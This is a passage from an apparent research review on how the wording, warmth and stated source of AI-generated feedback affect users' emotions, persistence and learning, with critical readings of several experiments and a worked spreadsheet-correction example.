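*Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students* (Tian and Qiu, 2026) reports an effect that is hard to reconcile with the Queensland results. In one of its four experiments, 129 students in Shenzhen saw a mock-up of a learning platform with a pre-written conversation. When asked why a maths problem was hard to understand, the human-like assistant replied, "I think these math problems might just be a little shy", while the other assistant answered in neutral, impersonal language. Positive emotion averaged 4.25 out of 5 with the human-like wording and 2.53 with the neutral wording (d = 2.28). With an effect that large, the average student in the human-like group would report more positive emotion than about 99% of the neutral group.

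A picture had an even larger effect. In another experiment, 118 students saw the icon of a translation app. The icon scored 4.32 for positive emotion when it had a smiling face, a headset and a thumbs-up, and 2.38 when it had no human features. A cheerful icon is pleasant to look at, but it is hard to believe that it made people almost two points happier, more excited and more hopeful.

The way Tian and Qiu measured emotion probably explains much of this. They asked students how far they agreed that the assistant "made me feel" happy, excited, hopeful and so on. Students who had just read a few impersonal sentences had little reason to agree, even if they were in a good mood. The answers may therefore reflect how cheerful the assistant seemed more than how cheerful the students were. The researchers also asked how human-like the assistant was before they asked about emotions, which gave students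 a strong hint about what the study was investigating.

The students also had nothing at stake. The joke about shy maths problems doesn't explain the maths, and a student who was really stuck the night before an exam might find it infuriating. The Queensland students, by contrast, had received comments on their own graded work for weeks. The neutral comments they received also included some praise, so the two styles differed less.

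Tian and Qiu explain the effect by arguing that human-like wording gives students a sense of social presence, which then makes them feel better. But the wording had only half as large an effect on social presence (d = 1.14) as on positive emotion, so even a perfect link between the two could account for at most half of the emotional effect. Students may just have enjoyed the joke. Tian and Qiu also report an overall effect of 0.39 in their statistical model, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 1.72 points between the groups.

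These experiments are reasonable evidence that students prefer a warm, funny assistant to an impersonal one at first sight. They provide little evidence of how anyone feels after a month of corrections, and Tian and Qiu acknowledge that they measured only immediate responses to prototypes.

### Lonely users

The other two experiments by Tian and Qiu tested whether lonely students respond more strongly. Students first answered three questions about lacking companionship, being ignored and feeling isolated from others. In the experiment on wording, 224 students then saw one of two versions of an online classroom. In one, the assistant wrote, "Are you ready? I'm your personal learning assistant", and told them they would surely do even better than yesterday. In the other, it wrote, "Please complete your learning task", and said that this would unlock the next stage.

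The human-like wording raised positive emotion by 1.76 points among students one standard deviation lonelier than average, and by 0.50 among those one standard deviation less lonely than average. The experiment on pictures, with 270 students and a cheerful crown-shaped character, showed the same pattern with smaller effects (0.83 points against 0.31). In both experiments, social presence helped explain the effect only among the lonelier students.

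Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory predicts this result, since people who want company should be quicker to find it in a machine. But researchers can't assign people to be lonely, and lonely students may differ from others in ways that matter more, such as low mood. It is also unclear which version had the effect. Lonely students may have enjoyed the warm greeting more than others did, or found the impersonal one more dispiriting. In the second case, ordinary politeness might be enough to help them, without a "personal learning assistant".

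Companionable wording may be most misleading to the users who respond to it most strongly, and this is the main difficulty for designers. Tian and Qiu stress that their results do not show that a friendly assistant makes anyone less lonely, and they warn that lonely students may overestimate its emotional capacities or come to rely on it too much. An assistant usually cannot identify lonely users, and a product that tried to do so in order to be more charming would deserve suspicion. Warm comments about the user's work are safer because they can please a lonely user without suggesting a friendship.

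### Reassurance after failure

Unlike praise, reassurance is for people who need support when things have gone badly. Gelbrich, Hagel and Orsingher (2021), in *Emotional Support from a Digital Assistant in Technology-Mediated Services*, tested both in four experiments. In the first, 77 people imagined using a fitness app to reach 10,000 steps in a day. The app showed 6,171 steps and told them they had missed their goal. Half of them also read, "What a pity! You can be proud of yourself anyway", and a hope that tomorrow would go better. Those who read this message rated their satisfaction with the app at 5.39 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw only the result.

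In the second experiment, 72 other people imagined reaching 11,171 steps. Adding "Great! You can be proud of yourself" raised satisfaction from 4.60 to 5.31. Kind words seem to have helped more after failure (1.17 points) than after success (0.71), but the difference is small enough that, with two experiments of this size, it could easily be due to chance. People who failed and got reassurance were about as satisfied as people who succeeded and got praise. This is good for the app's maker, but may be less good for users if missing the goal stops bothering them.

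Gelbrich and colleagues measured satisfaction and the assistant's warmth, but not disappointment, shame or any other specific emotion. People can be pleased with an app and still be cross with themselves, so the experiments can't show that reassurance made people feel less bad about failing.

The third and fourth experiments recorded what people did. In the third, 206 people played an online memory game. They studied ten sets of three icons for 40 seconds and then picked the icon missing from each set. After each answer, the game showed them whether they were right. For half of them, it added remarks such as "Go on like this!" or "Never mind!" At the end, everyone could play up to seven more rounds. Those who received the remarks played an average of 3.29 extra rounds, compared with 2.40 for the others (p = 0.032). Half the participants also saw a woman's face beside the feedback, but this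 made no significant difference.

In the fourth experiment, a language app taught another 206 people ten Italian words, with recorded feedback in a woman's voice. The same kinds of remarks raised the average number of extra words people chose to learn from 1.93 to 2.69 (p = 0.024), though about half of the participants chose none. The effect was small in both experiments (d of about 0.3), but it appeared in two different tasks and in people's behaviour.

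Most of the remarks in these two experiments were praise, because people got about three-quarters of the answers right. The results therefore support a mixture of praise and reassurance, but they can't show what reassurance does alone. That would be useful to know, because people who get most answers wrong may not want to hear "Never mind!" after every mistake.

The researchers argue that kind words make the assistant seem warmer, that this warmth makes people more satisfied, and that satisfaction makes them continue. The first step is well supported, because the researchers controlled the assistant's words and warmth ratings rose clearly in every experiment. The evidence for the last step is weaker, because people in the language experiment chose how many extra words to learn before they rated their satisfaction. Choosing to continue may have led them to report being satisfied.

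Gelbrich and colleagues also had 85 people take the vocabulary test with a human assistant over an audio call. Kind words made almost no difference to how long these people continued (3.10 extra words against 2.95), and the researchers conclude that such words increase persistence only when they come from a digital assistant. But the effect on persistence did not differ significantly between the human and the digital assistant (p = 0.272), so the comparison doesn't establish this. The evidence on warmth is firmer. Kind words raised the digital assistant's warmth rating from 4.33 to 5.67, level with the human's, which was about the same with or without them. People apparently assume that a person is warm until they learn otherwise, but don't assume this of software unless it uses kind words.

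Some of the reassurance would be hard to defend in a real product. People who scored 50 points or less in the memory game read, "Next time, it is going to be better for sure", which nobody can promise. "You got four right, and most people do better on a second try" would be kinder and more informative, provided the product's maker has figures showing that it is true.

### Matching the words to the situation

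The reported benefits of kind words tend to shrink as the study task gets closer to real work. Students who looked at a mock-up reported a very large improvement in mood (d above 2), and people who imagined missing a step target were more satisfied (d about 0.9). People who played a game or learned vocabulary carried on longer (d about 0.3). Students who received extra praise on graded coursework for four weeks reported no more enjoyment than classmates who received neutral comments. These studies measured different things, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable. Even so, if a team tests a friendly style by showing people screenshots, the benefit will probably be much smaller once the product is in use.

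For the spreadsheet user, the evidence favours a brief, true compliment and a little reassurance, followed by the correction. An assistant might write, "The other totals are right. B14 leaves out row 13, which is easy to miss when someone adds a row later. Changing the range to B2:B13 would include it." If the user makes the same mistake in six places, the assistant needs to offer the praise and reassurance only once.

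The table lists the kinds of wording that researchers have tested and how far the results can guide a designer.

| Situation | Wording tested | Feeling likely to change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user misses a goal | "You can be proud of yourself anyway" | More satisfaction with the app; effect on disappointment unknown | Moderate. Gelbrich and colleagues found a large effect, but 77 people only imagined the failure |
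| The user reaches a goal | "Great! You can be proud of yourself" | More satisfaction with the app | Weak to moderate. The effect was smaller, and 72 people only imagined the success |
| The user practises a series of short tasks | "Go on like this!" or "Never mind!" | More willingness to continue | Moderate. Gelbrich and colleagues found small effects on behaviour in two experiments with 206 people each |
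| The user has corrections to make | "Awesome job!" and emojis around the suggestions | Less annoyance, but no more enjoyment, hope or pride | Weak. Alsaiari and colleagues surveyed 101 students, and the result misses a strict threshold |
| The user succeeds at something easy | Praise for the success | More pleasure, with no sign of insult | Weak. Mishra tested basic text in 2006, and praise from a language model may imply more |
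| A lonely student starts a lesson | "I'm your personal learning assistant" | More happiness and excitement at first sight | Weak for real use. Tian and Qiu found large effects, but only with mock-ups |
| The user has done nothing to earn praise | Compliments unrelated to the work | Better mood, and a higher opinion of the work | Weak. Fogg and Nass tested 41 people, and the second effect is a reason to avoid such praise |

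## Wording feedback so that work improves

Users may enjoy an assistant's feedback, or practise longer because of it, without doing better work. Even feedback from people helps less reliably than most of us assume. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) gathered 607 comparisons between people who got feedback on a task and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but worsened it in more than a third of the comparisons.

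Chance accounts for only part of the third of comparisons that came out negative. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each. If feedback always helped by 0.4 standard deviations, roughly one in ten comparisons of that size would come out negative. Whether the feedback reported success or failure also made no difference on average. Kluger and DeNisi therefore looked for an explanation in what feedback makes people think about.

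### Feedback intervention theory

In *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi (1998) propose that people compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close any gap they notice. They also propose that people's attention is limited, so a gap they overlook doesn't affect what they do, and that feedback changes which gap they work on by moving their attention.

Feedback can direct a person's attention to the details of a task, the task as a whole, or the self. "B14 leaves out row 13" directs a spreadsheet user to one formula, and "One of your totals is wrong" directs them to the whole sheet. "You're a natural at this!" makes them think about their own ability, and perhaps about how to keep the assistant's good opinion. The results from 1996 suggest that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self.

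In Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 data, feedback containing praise and feedback containing destructive criticism both helped performance less than feedback that didn't draw attention to the self. Kluger and DeNisi explain that thinking about oneself uses mental capacity that the task needs and stirs up feelings that can interfere with the work. Even pleasant feelings may interfere, since people who beat a standard tend to have more thoughts unrelated to the task.

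Task difficulty should also matter. Attention to the self may even help on a simple or familiar task, much as an audience can help people do something they have mastered, but it should hurt on a complex one. People who are struggling, who probably need feedback most, benefit least from the usual kind.

One task can contain both easy and hard parts. Kluger and DeNisi describe a master's thesis by Kairi in which people had to press the odd one out of three lights. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hands faster but seemed to take longer to decide, although the difference in decision time was not statistically significant. An assistant that feels like another person's presence might likewise make someone type faster but think more slowly.

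The theory is better as a source of predictions than as a set of proven rules. The evidence on praise came from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways, so it is weaker than evidence from an experiment that varies only the praise. The 1998 article is also mainly about motivation and does not cover learning, whereas most experiments on AI feedback test what students have learned.

### What the theory predicts for praise from software

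The prediction depends on whether users treat a comment from software as a judgement of themselves. If people respond to computers as social actors, "You're a natural at this!" should distract them about as much as it would coming from a colleague. Someone learning to write formulas would do worse when a correction came with that praise than when it came alone, but the praise would do little harm to someone filling in a familiar form and might speed them up.

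Praise that describes the work, such as "The formulas in column C are all correct", should do less harm because it keeps the user's attention on the spreadsheet. If users take a computer's praise at face value, as Mishra's participants did, they have less to think about, so praise should do little harm and little good. Either way, there is little reason to expect praise alone to improve difficult work.

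Kind words could still help on easy tasks. Gelbrich and colleagues found that people carried on longer with a memory game and a vocabulary app when the feedback was kind, and most of their answers were right. But the researchers measured how much more people chose to do, not how well they did it.

Asking users whether they like feedback won't settle whether it improves their work. Kluger and DeNisi criticise Ammons's influential 1956 review for treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance. A product team makes the same mistake if it takes five-star ratings of friendly feedback as evidence of better work.

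### Spoken praise after every quiz question

In *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested spoken praise and encouragement with 112 university students. The students practised with 15 multiple-choice questions about the immune system and saw a written explanation after each answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to get the spoken feedback, an animated agent, both or neither. The voice offered praise such as "You're doing great!" after a right answer and encouragement such as "Keep going, do not lose heart" after a wrong one. The agent was a man shown from the shoulders up, who moved his head and lips as he spoke.

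The program timed how long each student kept the explanations open. About ten minutes after practising, the students took a retention test and a transfer test. The transfer test had three short-answer questions, including one on why antibodies against dengue take 14 days to appear after a first infection but only a day after a second.

The table gives the average for each group.

| Group | Transfer (out of 30) | Retention (out of 18) | Seconds spent on explanations | Mental effort (1 to 9) |
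|---|---|---|---|---|
| No praise, no agent | 15.4 | 9.5 | 443 | 5.0 |
| Praise only | 11.5 | 10.2 | 188 | 5.6 |
| Agent only | 11.1 | 10.1 | 159 | 5.3 |
| Praise and agent | 11.4 | 9.1 | 166 | 5.6 |

Among students without the agent, those who heard praise scored 3.8 points lower on transfer than those who didn't (d of about 0.8). They spent about 13 seconds on each explanation, compared with 30 for students who heard no praise. Their retention was no worse. Across the groups with and without the agent, praise raised students' ratings of their own mental effort (p = 0.035) but had no significant effect on positive or negative emotions.

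The evidence on transfer is weaker than the gap suggests, although the gap appears to fit feedback intervention theory. Across all four groups, praise had no significant effect on transfer (p = 0.22). The test of whether its effect depended on the agent was not significant either (p = 0.072), and researchers normally compare individual groups only when that test is significant. Tang and colleagues still made four such comparisons. The one for praise without the agent gave p = 0.039, which is above the threshold of about 0.013 that a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons would require.

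A more serious doubt is that the harm may have come from hearing a voice, whatever it said. The agent spoke even when it gave no praise, so only the group with neither the agent nor praise worked in silence. The three groups that heard a voice scored within half a point of each other on transfer and spent similar amounts of time reading. The fairest test of the praise itself compares the two groups with the agent, because both heard someone speak. They scored 11.4 with praise and 11.1 without it (p = 0.71).

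The contrast is therefore poor evidence that praise harms learning. It is somewhat better evidence against having a voice talk while someone reads an explanation, though even that depends on how well one group of 27 students did in silence.

### Less reading, or more distraction?

The gap in reading time is much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), although a few very slow readers may have exaggerated it. Times in the silent group varied widely, with a mean of 443 seconds and a standard deviation of 360.

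One possible reason people read less when there is a voice is that they hear a spoken comment as the end of the exchange and click "Next question" once it finishes. Students may also take "You're doing great!" to mean that they have nothing more to learn from a question they got right. Both ideas are guesses, but a team could test them by playing the comment only after the student has closed the explanation.

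Lost reading time could explain why transfer was lower but retention was not. A student can pick up a fact from the practice question, but needs the explanation to work out why a second dengue infection is different. Tang and colleagues did not test whether reading time accounted for the transfer scores.

The students' own reports give little support to distraction, the other obvious mechanism. The groups did not differ significantly in how inconvenient they found the design for learning, though people may not notice that something has distracted them. Tang and colleagues call the effort ratings "learning engagement" and count their rise as a benefit, but a student working hard to ignore a voice would also report more effort.

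Praise raised students' motivation ratings when the agent delivered it, from 3.43 to 3.75 out of 5 (p = 0.032). However, students who had neither praise nor an agent averaged 3.61. Adding both features to plain text would therefore have increased motivation very little, and students would have read far less of the explanations.

Written praise seems to be less disruptive. When Alsaiari and colleagues had a language model add praise and emojis to its comments on coursework, the median quality of the finished work was 4.10 both with and without the additions (p = 0.47). The result doesn't show that the extra praise helped or hurt, but it can't rule out a small effect. (The section on testing explains what a null result can exclude.) Readers can skip written praise, and these students may have done so.

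### Sympathy compared with explanation

Lang, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment to separate the effects of emotional and informative feedback (*The Impact of Emotional Feedback and Elaborated Feedback of a Pedagogical Agent*). The participants were 117 undergraduates who had finished a course in psychological statistics. They answered ten multiple-choice questions. After each one, they clicked a button to report confusion, boredom, frustration, enjoyment or satisfaction, and an animated teacher told them whether their answer was right.

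For half the students, the teacher also responded to the emotion. A student who was confused and had answered wrongly saw a distressed face and the words "I am sad to see you confused. Cheer up, never give up!" The researchers separately varied whether the teacher explained the answer. For a question about the harmonic mean, for example, the explanation gave the right answer, the formula, and the steps for applying it to the question's numbers.

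Everyone then took a transfer test of ten new questions, each matched to one of the practice questions. The table gives the average scores.

| | Told only right or wrong | Given the answer and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Sympathetic teacher | 5.5 | 7.2 |

The explanations raised scores by about 1.5 points (d of about 0.7). Students with the sympathetic teacher scored about 0.4 points lower, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Sympathy also didn't make the explanations more effective.

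Lang and colleagues report the wrong effect size for explanation. They give a partial eta squared of 0.046, which would mean that explanation accounted for less than 5% of the variation in scores left after other factors. This measure equals F divided by the sum of F and the error degrees of freedom. Their F is 34.79 with 107 error degrees of freedom, so the value should be 34.79 / 141.79, or about 0.245. They also report 0.046 for the effect of explanation on how students saw the teacher, where it matches the F of 5.22, so they probably copied it by mistake.

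The averages confirm that the effect was substantial. Without statistical adjustment, they imply an F of about 15, three times the value that corresponds to an eta squared of 0.046. The larger F in the paper comes partly from an adjustment for prior knowledge, which Lang and colleagues measured by students' scores on the practice questions. Those scores are not an ideal measure, because students were already getting feedback as they practiced. The groups that got explanations had scored about a point lower in practice, so the adjustment makes the explanations look more effective. The unadjusted difference of 1.5 points is safer to use.

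Students with the sympathetic teacher reported less confusion afterwards (p = 0.01), but not significantly less boredom or frustration, or significantly more enjoyment or satisfaction. The confusion result needs caution because Lang and colleagues report averages of 5.07 and 5.14 for the neutral teacher on what they describe as a five-point scale, so either the averages or the description must be wrong.

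Explanations raised students' motivation by about 0.33 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), and sympathy raised it by about 0.17 (p = 0.06). Knowing how to solve the problem apparently motivated students at least as much as hearing that the teacher was sad for them, so a team with time for only one improvement should write better explanations.

All of this applies to learning a method and using it on similar questions within half an hour. The matched test questions resembled the practice much more than a new kind of problem at work would.

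### Encouragement before the answer

In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model should encourage students to try again before giving them the answer, as teachers often do. They analysed data from 199 American college students recruited online. The students worked through 13 tasks about when pictures and words together help people learn, and OpenAI's GPT-5 commented on their answers.

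Half the students got sequenced feedback. The first comment praised what was good about their answer and gave hints but not the solution. If they still struggled, the next comment gave the correct answer and explained it. The other half got the correct answer and an explanation every time.

Students who got the answer straight away scored 11.24 out of 20 on the final test, while those who got sequenced feedback scored 10.40, after adjusting for scores on an identical test at the start (p = 0.02, d of about 0.3). Both groups had spent about half an hour on the tasks. Even so, the students who got sequenced feedback rated it as more encouraging (4.39 against 3.95 out of 5) and better at supporting their independence (3.67 against 3.32). They also reported more mental effort.

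Cao and colleagues then estimated how the sequence affected the test scores. They found two pathways that worked against each other:

- **Encouragement:** the sequence made students feel more encouraged, and students who felt more encouraged scored higher. This was worth about +0.22 points.
- **Repeated submissions:** the sequence led students to submit three or more answers on more of the tasks (2.1 against 1.5), and students who did this more often scored lower. This cost about 0.19 points.

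The two nearly cancel out, so they can't explain why the sequence did worse. None of the measures accounted for the remaining direct effect of −0.90 points, which is slightly larger than the whole loss.

Neither pathway is strong evidence of causation, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of feedback but not how encouraged students felt or how often they resubmitted. Students who understood the material probably felt more encouraged because they got more praise, and would have scored well anyway. Those who were lost probably submitted more answers and would have scored badly. Cao and colleagues plausibly suggest that students rushed through the first comment to reach the answer, but the logs they report don't show whether students were impatient or confused.

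The difference in feedback may explain more of the loss. In the sequenced group, students who chose the right answer on their first try got praise and some advice for further study. In the other group, students who did so also got an explanation of why the answer was right. Students can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and praise alone does not correct the misunderstanding behind a lucky guess. An AI assistant may also leave a misunderstanding uncorrected if it says "Well done" when a wrong formula happens to give the right total.

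The first comment was warmer but also left out the answer, and Cao and colleagues didn't test a warm comment that included it, so the experiment doesn't show that an encouraging tone lowers scores. Their results are a reason not to withhold information for the sake of encouragement, at least when people have half an hour and are tested immediately. The researchers acknowledge that a delayed test, or tasks that need more advanced thinking, might have favoured the sequence.

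Direct answers weren't discouraging, either. Students who got nothing else still rated their feedback 3.95 out of 5 for encouragement.

### What helps a confused student next

Controlled experiments usually measure learning at the end of a session. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) instead looked at what students typed next after an AI tutor's feedback. They used 16,851 exchanges between students on an undergraduate AI course and a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A second language model labelled the exchanges, and its labels for confusion and understanding agreed closely with those of two human coders on a sample.

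The labels marked 1,718 points at which a student was still confused after an earlier reply. Sharmin and colleagues examined whether the tutor's next reply used affective language (acknowledging the difficulty or offering encouragement), whether it gave a concrete example, comparison or analogy, and how many words it contained. They then checked whether the student's following message showed understanding or more confusion.

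Affective language had no detectable link with either. Students showed understanding after 10.1% of the replies that contained it and 11.9% of those that didn't. After the researchers adjusted for the other two features, the odds of understanding were 1.03 times as high with affective language (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.67). The interval is wide because only 198 of the replies contained such language, so a useful benefit or a noticeable harm could still exist.

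Concrete examples looked more promising. Students showed understanding after 21.1% of replies with an example and 11.2% of replies without one. The adjusted odds of showing understanding were about twice as high with an example (the interval for the odds ratio was 1.23 to 3.51). But the tutor gave an example in only 90 of these replies, so the 21.1% represents just 19 student messages.

Longer replies tended to have worse results. Each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds of understanding and 10% higher odds of continued confusion. The average reply was 442 words long. Of the shortest quarter of replies, 16.2% led to understanding, compared with 6.1% of the longest quarter.

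This doesn't show that shortening a reply would help, because the tutor may have written more when the problem was harder. Sharmin and colleagues also counted students as having understood if they moved on to a new topic without further signs of confusion, though some of them had probably given up. Even so, the results match those of the experiment by Lang and colleagues, in which information improved the work but sympathy didn't.

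Yin and colleagues (2025), in *npj Science of Learning*, compared kinds of chatbot feedback while recording students' brain activity. They kept the feedback to a standard length, which removes one of the main problems with the tutoring logs. According to Sharmin and colleagues' summary, praise and encouragement helped students remember material, but had about the same effect as neutral feedback on transfer and on students' awareness of their own understanding. Feedback that prompted students to reflect on their thinking did better on transfer.

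That last result refines the warning about drawing users' attention to themselves. A question such as "How did you decide where the range should end?" is about the user, but unlike "You're so clever!", it directs them to a step in the task.

### The order of a message

These results favour putting the information first and keeping any kind words short. None of the experiments moved the same compliment from the start of a message to the end, so the exact order is an inference from what people learned and how much they read. For the spreadsheet user, an assistant could write:

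"B14 should add up every expense, but its range stops at B12 and leaves out row 13. A range doesn't always grow when someone adds a row below it. Changing the range to B2:B13 would fix the total. The chart may have the same gap, so its last point is worth checking. The other totals are right."

Feedback should open with the error and the goal it affects. Kluger and DeNisi recommend giving feedback only together with clear goals, because a goal directs attention to the task. If the assistant doesn't know the goal, it should leave it out instead of guessing.

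The second sentence gives the reason, which the user needs to avoid the same mistake next month, and the remedy follows immediately. "You're so close! Have another look at your range" would sound more encouraging, but students in Cao and colleagues' study learned less when the answer came later. A teacher who wants pupils to find the error themselves may have good reason to delay the answer, and should then test what they can do afterwards without help.

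The fourth sentence, which applies the explanation to a second case, is the least tested part of the message. Concrete examples were associated with better understanding in the tutoring logs, but nobody has shown that a sentence like this one improves transfer.

Praise comes last and is about the sheet. A team that wants to soften the correction could put "The other totals are right" first, since five words take little time to read. Longer reassurance, or any comment on the user's talent, should come after the remedy, where the reader can skip it.

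This version is 51 words, nearly four times as long as the plain correction, and not every user needs all of it. An accountant who has mistyped a range needs only the error and the remedy, while a beginner also needs the reason. If the assistant speaks its feedback, it should give the error and the remedy, then stay silent while the user reads the rest.

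## Telling users whether feedback comes from an AI or a person

What readers believe about the source of feedback can change its effect, even when the words stay the same. In the spreadsheet correction, "The other totals are right" may mean more from a colleague who spent ten minutes checking them than when a label says an AI wrote it. "One of your totals is wrong" may also sting more from the colleague.

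Comparing AI feedback with human feedback can't isolate the effect of telling users the source, because people and software also write different comments. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) adds that people take longer to reply, so a comparison may partly measure the effect of waiting. It cites a meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues of 41 studies, which found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback. Those studies did not separate the source from the content.

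### Changing only the label

Researchers test the effect of the stated source by randomly assigning people to read the same comments, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. Any difference between the groups larger than chance should then come from what readers believe about the source. When each participant's work needs its own comments, researchers can have one model, or one person, write all the feedback under both labels. The method usually involves deceiving some participants, and it works only if people believe the label.

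Earlier experiments with source labels had mixed results on which source people prefer, as the review in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) shows. In one, by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus, people trusted the feedback provider more when it was labelled as AI. In another, by Abendschein and colleagues, people rated a human grader as more competent and trustworthy. Lipnevich and Smith found that the label made little difference to students' essay performance. In a follow-up, however, some students who thought a computer had written their feedback discounted its praise because they assumed it praised everyone. Mishra's participants, by contrast, had taken a computer's praise at face value.

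People also form beliefs about who wrote feedback when it has no label. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave each of 273 trainee teachers in Germany one comment on a flawed learning goal for a maths lesson, written by an expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT. The trainees guessed the source, rated the comment and rewrote the goal. They recognised AI-written comments 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Those who mistook an AI's comment for a fellow student's rated it 1.2 points more useful on a ten-point scale than those who recognised it as AI-written, after adjustment for the comment's quality.

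Only the quality of the comments was significantly linked to how many suggestions trainees adopted. The real source was not, and neither was whether trainees guessed it correctly. However, the instructions told trainees to implement the suggestions, which left little room for prejudice against a source, and the analysis covered only 160 people. The guesses were also not randomly assigned, so some trainees may have decided that a machine wrote the comment because they found it unhelpful.

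### Care, and the fear of being judged

Vu and colleagues tested the label in live text chat. They recruited 27 students from introductory programming courses for two tutoring sessions, each planned to last about half an hour. The students had to explain in plain English what short pieces of Python code do. The researchers told them that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but one researcher wrote every message. That researcher followed the same protocol under both labels, with stock phrases such as "Nice work, you did that without help!" To explain why the "AI" was slow, the researchers said they had delayed its replies to give students time to think.

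The table gives the median score on each questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Tutor labelled human | Tutor labelled AI | Maximum | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with the tutor | 19 | 16 | 24 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 11 | 10 | 12 | 0.048 |
| Support for the student's own choices and views | 29 | 27 | 36 | 0.079 |
| Feeling of competence | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.805 |

None of the differences meets the Bonferroni threshold for four comparisons (0.0125). The interviews make the gap in connection more believable. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection, and "The tutor cares about me" was one of the items with the clearest differences. One student objected to the "AI" typing "haha" because it wasn't laughing.

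Four students said the human tutor motivated them more, and one of them valued the encouragement as part of a human connection. But five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human. One said of the AI, "I feel like I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." Another didn't want to overwhelm the human with questions and felt freer to send the AI several messages in a row. Some students said the pressure made them try harder.

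Some praise still worked when it was labeled as coming from an AI. One student liked "nice thinking" because it showed that the answer was on the right track, which doesn't depend on anyone caring about the student. Praise that informs may remain effective when labeled as AI feedback more often than praise that expresses affection, but the evidence for this is only a handful of interviews.

The label also changed what some students wrote. Nine were more sociable with the human, and seven gave the AI more explicit detail because they expected a person to work out what they meant without it. Three did the opposite and left the AI to organise their thoughts. An assistant can only comment on what users tell it, so a label could affect the quality of feedback as well as how users receive it.

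Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students remarked that the "human" sounded like an AI. Such doubts may have hidden part of the labels' effect. The tutor knew which label applied to each of the first ten students, and later analysed the interviews. The study did not measure learning, so it can't show whether care or pressure helped students learn.

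Fear of judgement may also depend on the setting. Morris and Maes asked participants how much they felt someone would judge their work, and the answers did not differ significantly by label. These participants submitted code and received written comments, whereas Vu and colleagues' students had to think aloud in front of their tutor.

### A human label that many people doubted

Morris and Maes tested whether the label changes how hard people work. Their 148 participants, recruited online, followed a four-part tutorial on making pictures and interactive graphics with code. After each part, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 commented on their program, with the same instructions for everyone about tone, structure and the balance of encouragement and correction. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

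- **Instant AI:** comments labelled as AI-generated, after five seconds
- **Delayed AI:** the same label, after 60 seconds
- **Delayed human:** comments attributed to a human teaching assistant, after 60 seconds

The two AI groups show what the delay does, and the two delayed groups show what the label does.

People who waited a minute for AI comments wrote more complex programs than those who got them at once (d = 0.55, p = 0.008), although they did not spend significantly longer on the task. The pause may have given them time to think. If the experiment had compared only instant AI with a slower human, this gain would have been attributed to the human. The complexity score counts features such as shapes, colours and loops, so a higher score doesn't show that people learned more. Two people in the delayed AI group thought the wait was a technical fault.

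People who believed their comments came from a human assistant spent about 16 minutes on each part, compared with 12 for those whose comments arrived just as slowly but were labelled as AI (d = 0.61, p = 0.013). This result narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. The first group did not rate the comments as significantly more helpful, so a satisfaction survey would probably not have revealed the difference.

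However, Morris and Maes excluded 23 of the 50 people who saw the human label from this comparison because they did not believe it. These doubters worked less than people who knew they were dealing with an AI. Judging from the effect sizes in the paper, they spent roughly 8.5 minutes on each part. Including them brings the average for the human label to about 12.5 minutes, almost the same as for the AI label. Telling people that the feedback came from a human therefore apparently did not help on average, although it may have helped those who believed it.

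The doubters also wrote less complex code than the delayed AI group (d = 0.77), and 26% of them said they skimmed the comments, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that people put in less effort when they sense a deception, and that an openly labelled AI avoids this because users are not led to believe in a relationship that could be betrayed. That is plausible, but the researchers could not assign doubt at random. They asked about belief at the end, when people who had got little from the comments may have been more likely to decide that no human wrote them. Doubters and believers were similar in age, coding experience and opinion of AI, but they may have differed in diligence or general suspicion.

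In *The Motivation Ceiling*, a post on the blog caitlinmaking, Morris claims less cautiously that believers "also wrote longer, more complex code". Neither difference was significant in the comparison with equal delays (p = 0.17 for length and 0.36 for complexity). There is better support for the paper's practical advice that an honest AI label is the safer default where users would doubt a human label.

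### Feedback from a manager who uses AI

Many managers now draft or polish feedback with AI, so the labels "AI" and "person" don't cover every case. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review from a supervisor. Everyone read the same text, which praised their work on deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. The researchers varied only their description of how the supervisor had produced it. The table shows the average reactions on seven-point scales.

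| Reaction | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor reviewed it | AI wrote it, supervisor sent it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling about the feedback | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 3.86 |
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Likelihood of asking the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on the relationship | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
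| Effect on motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| Dwelling on the feedback | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.45 |

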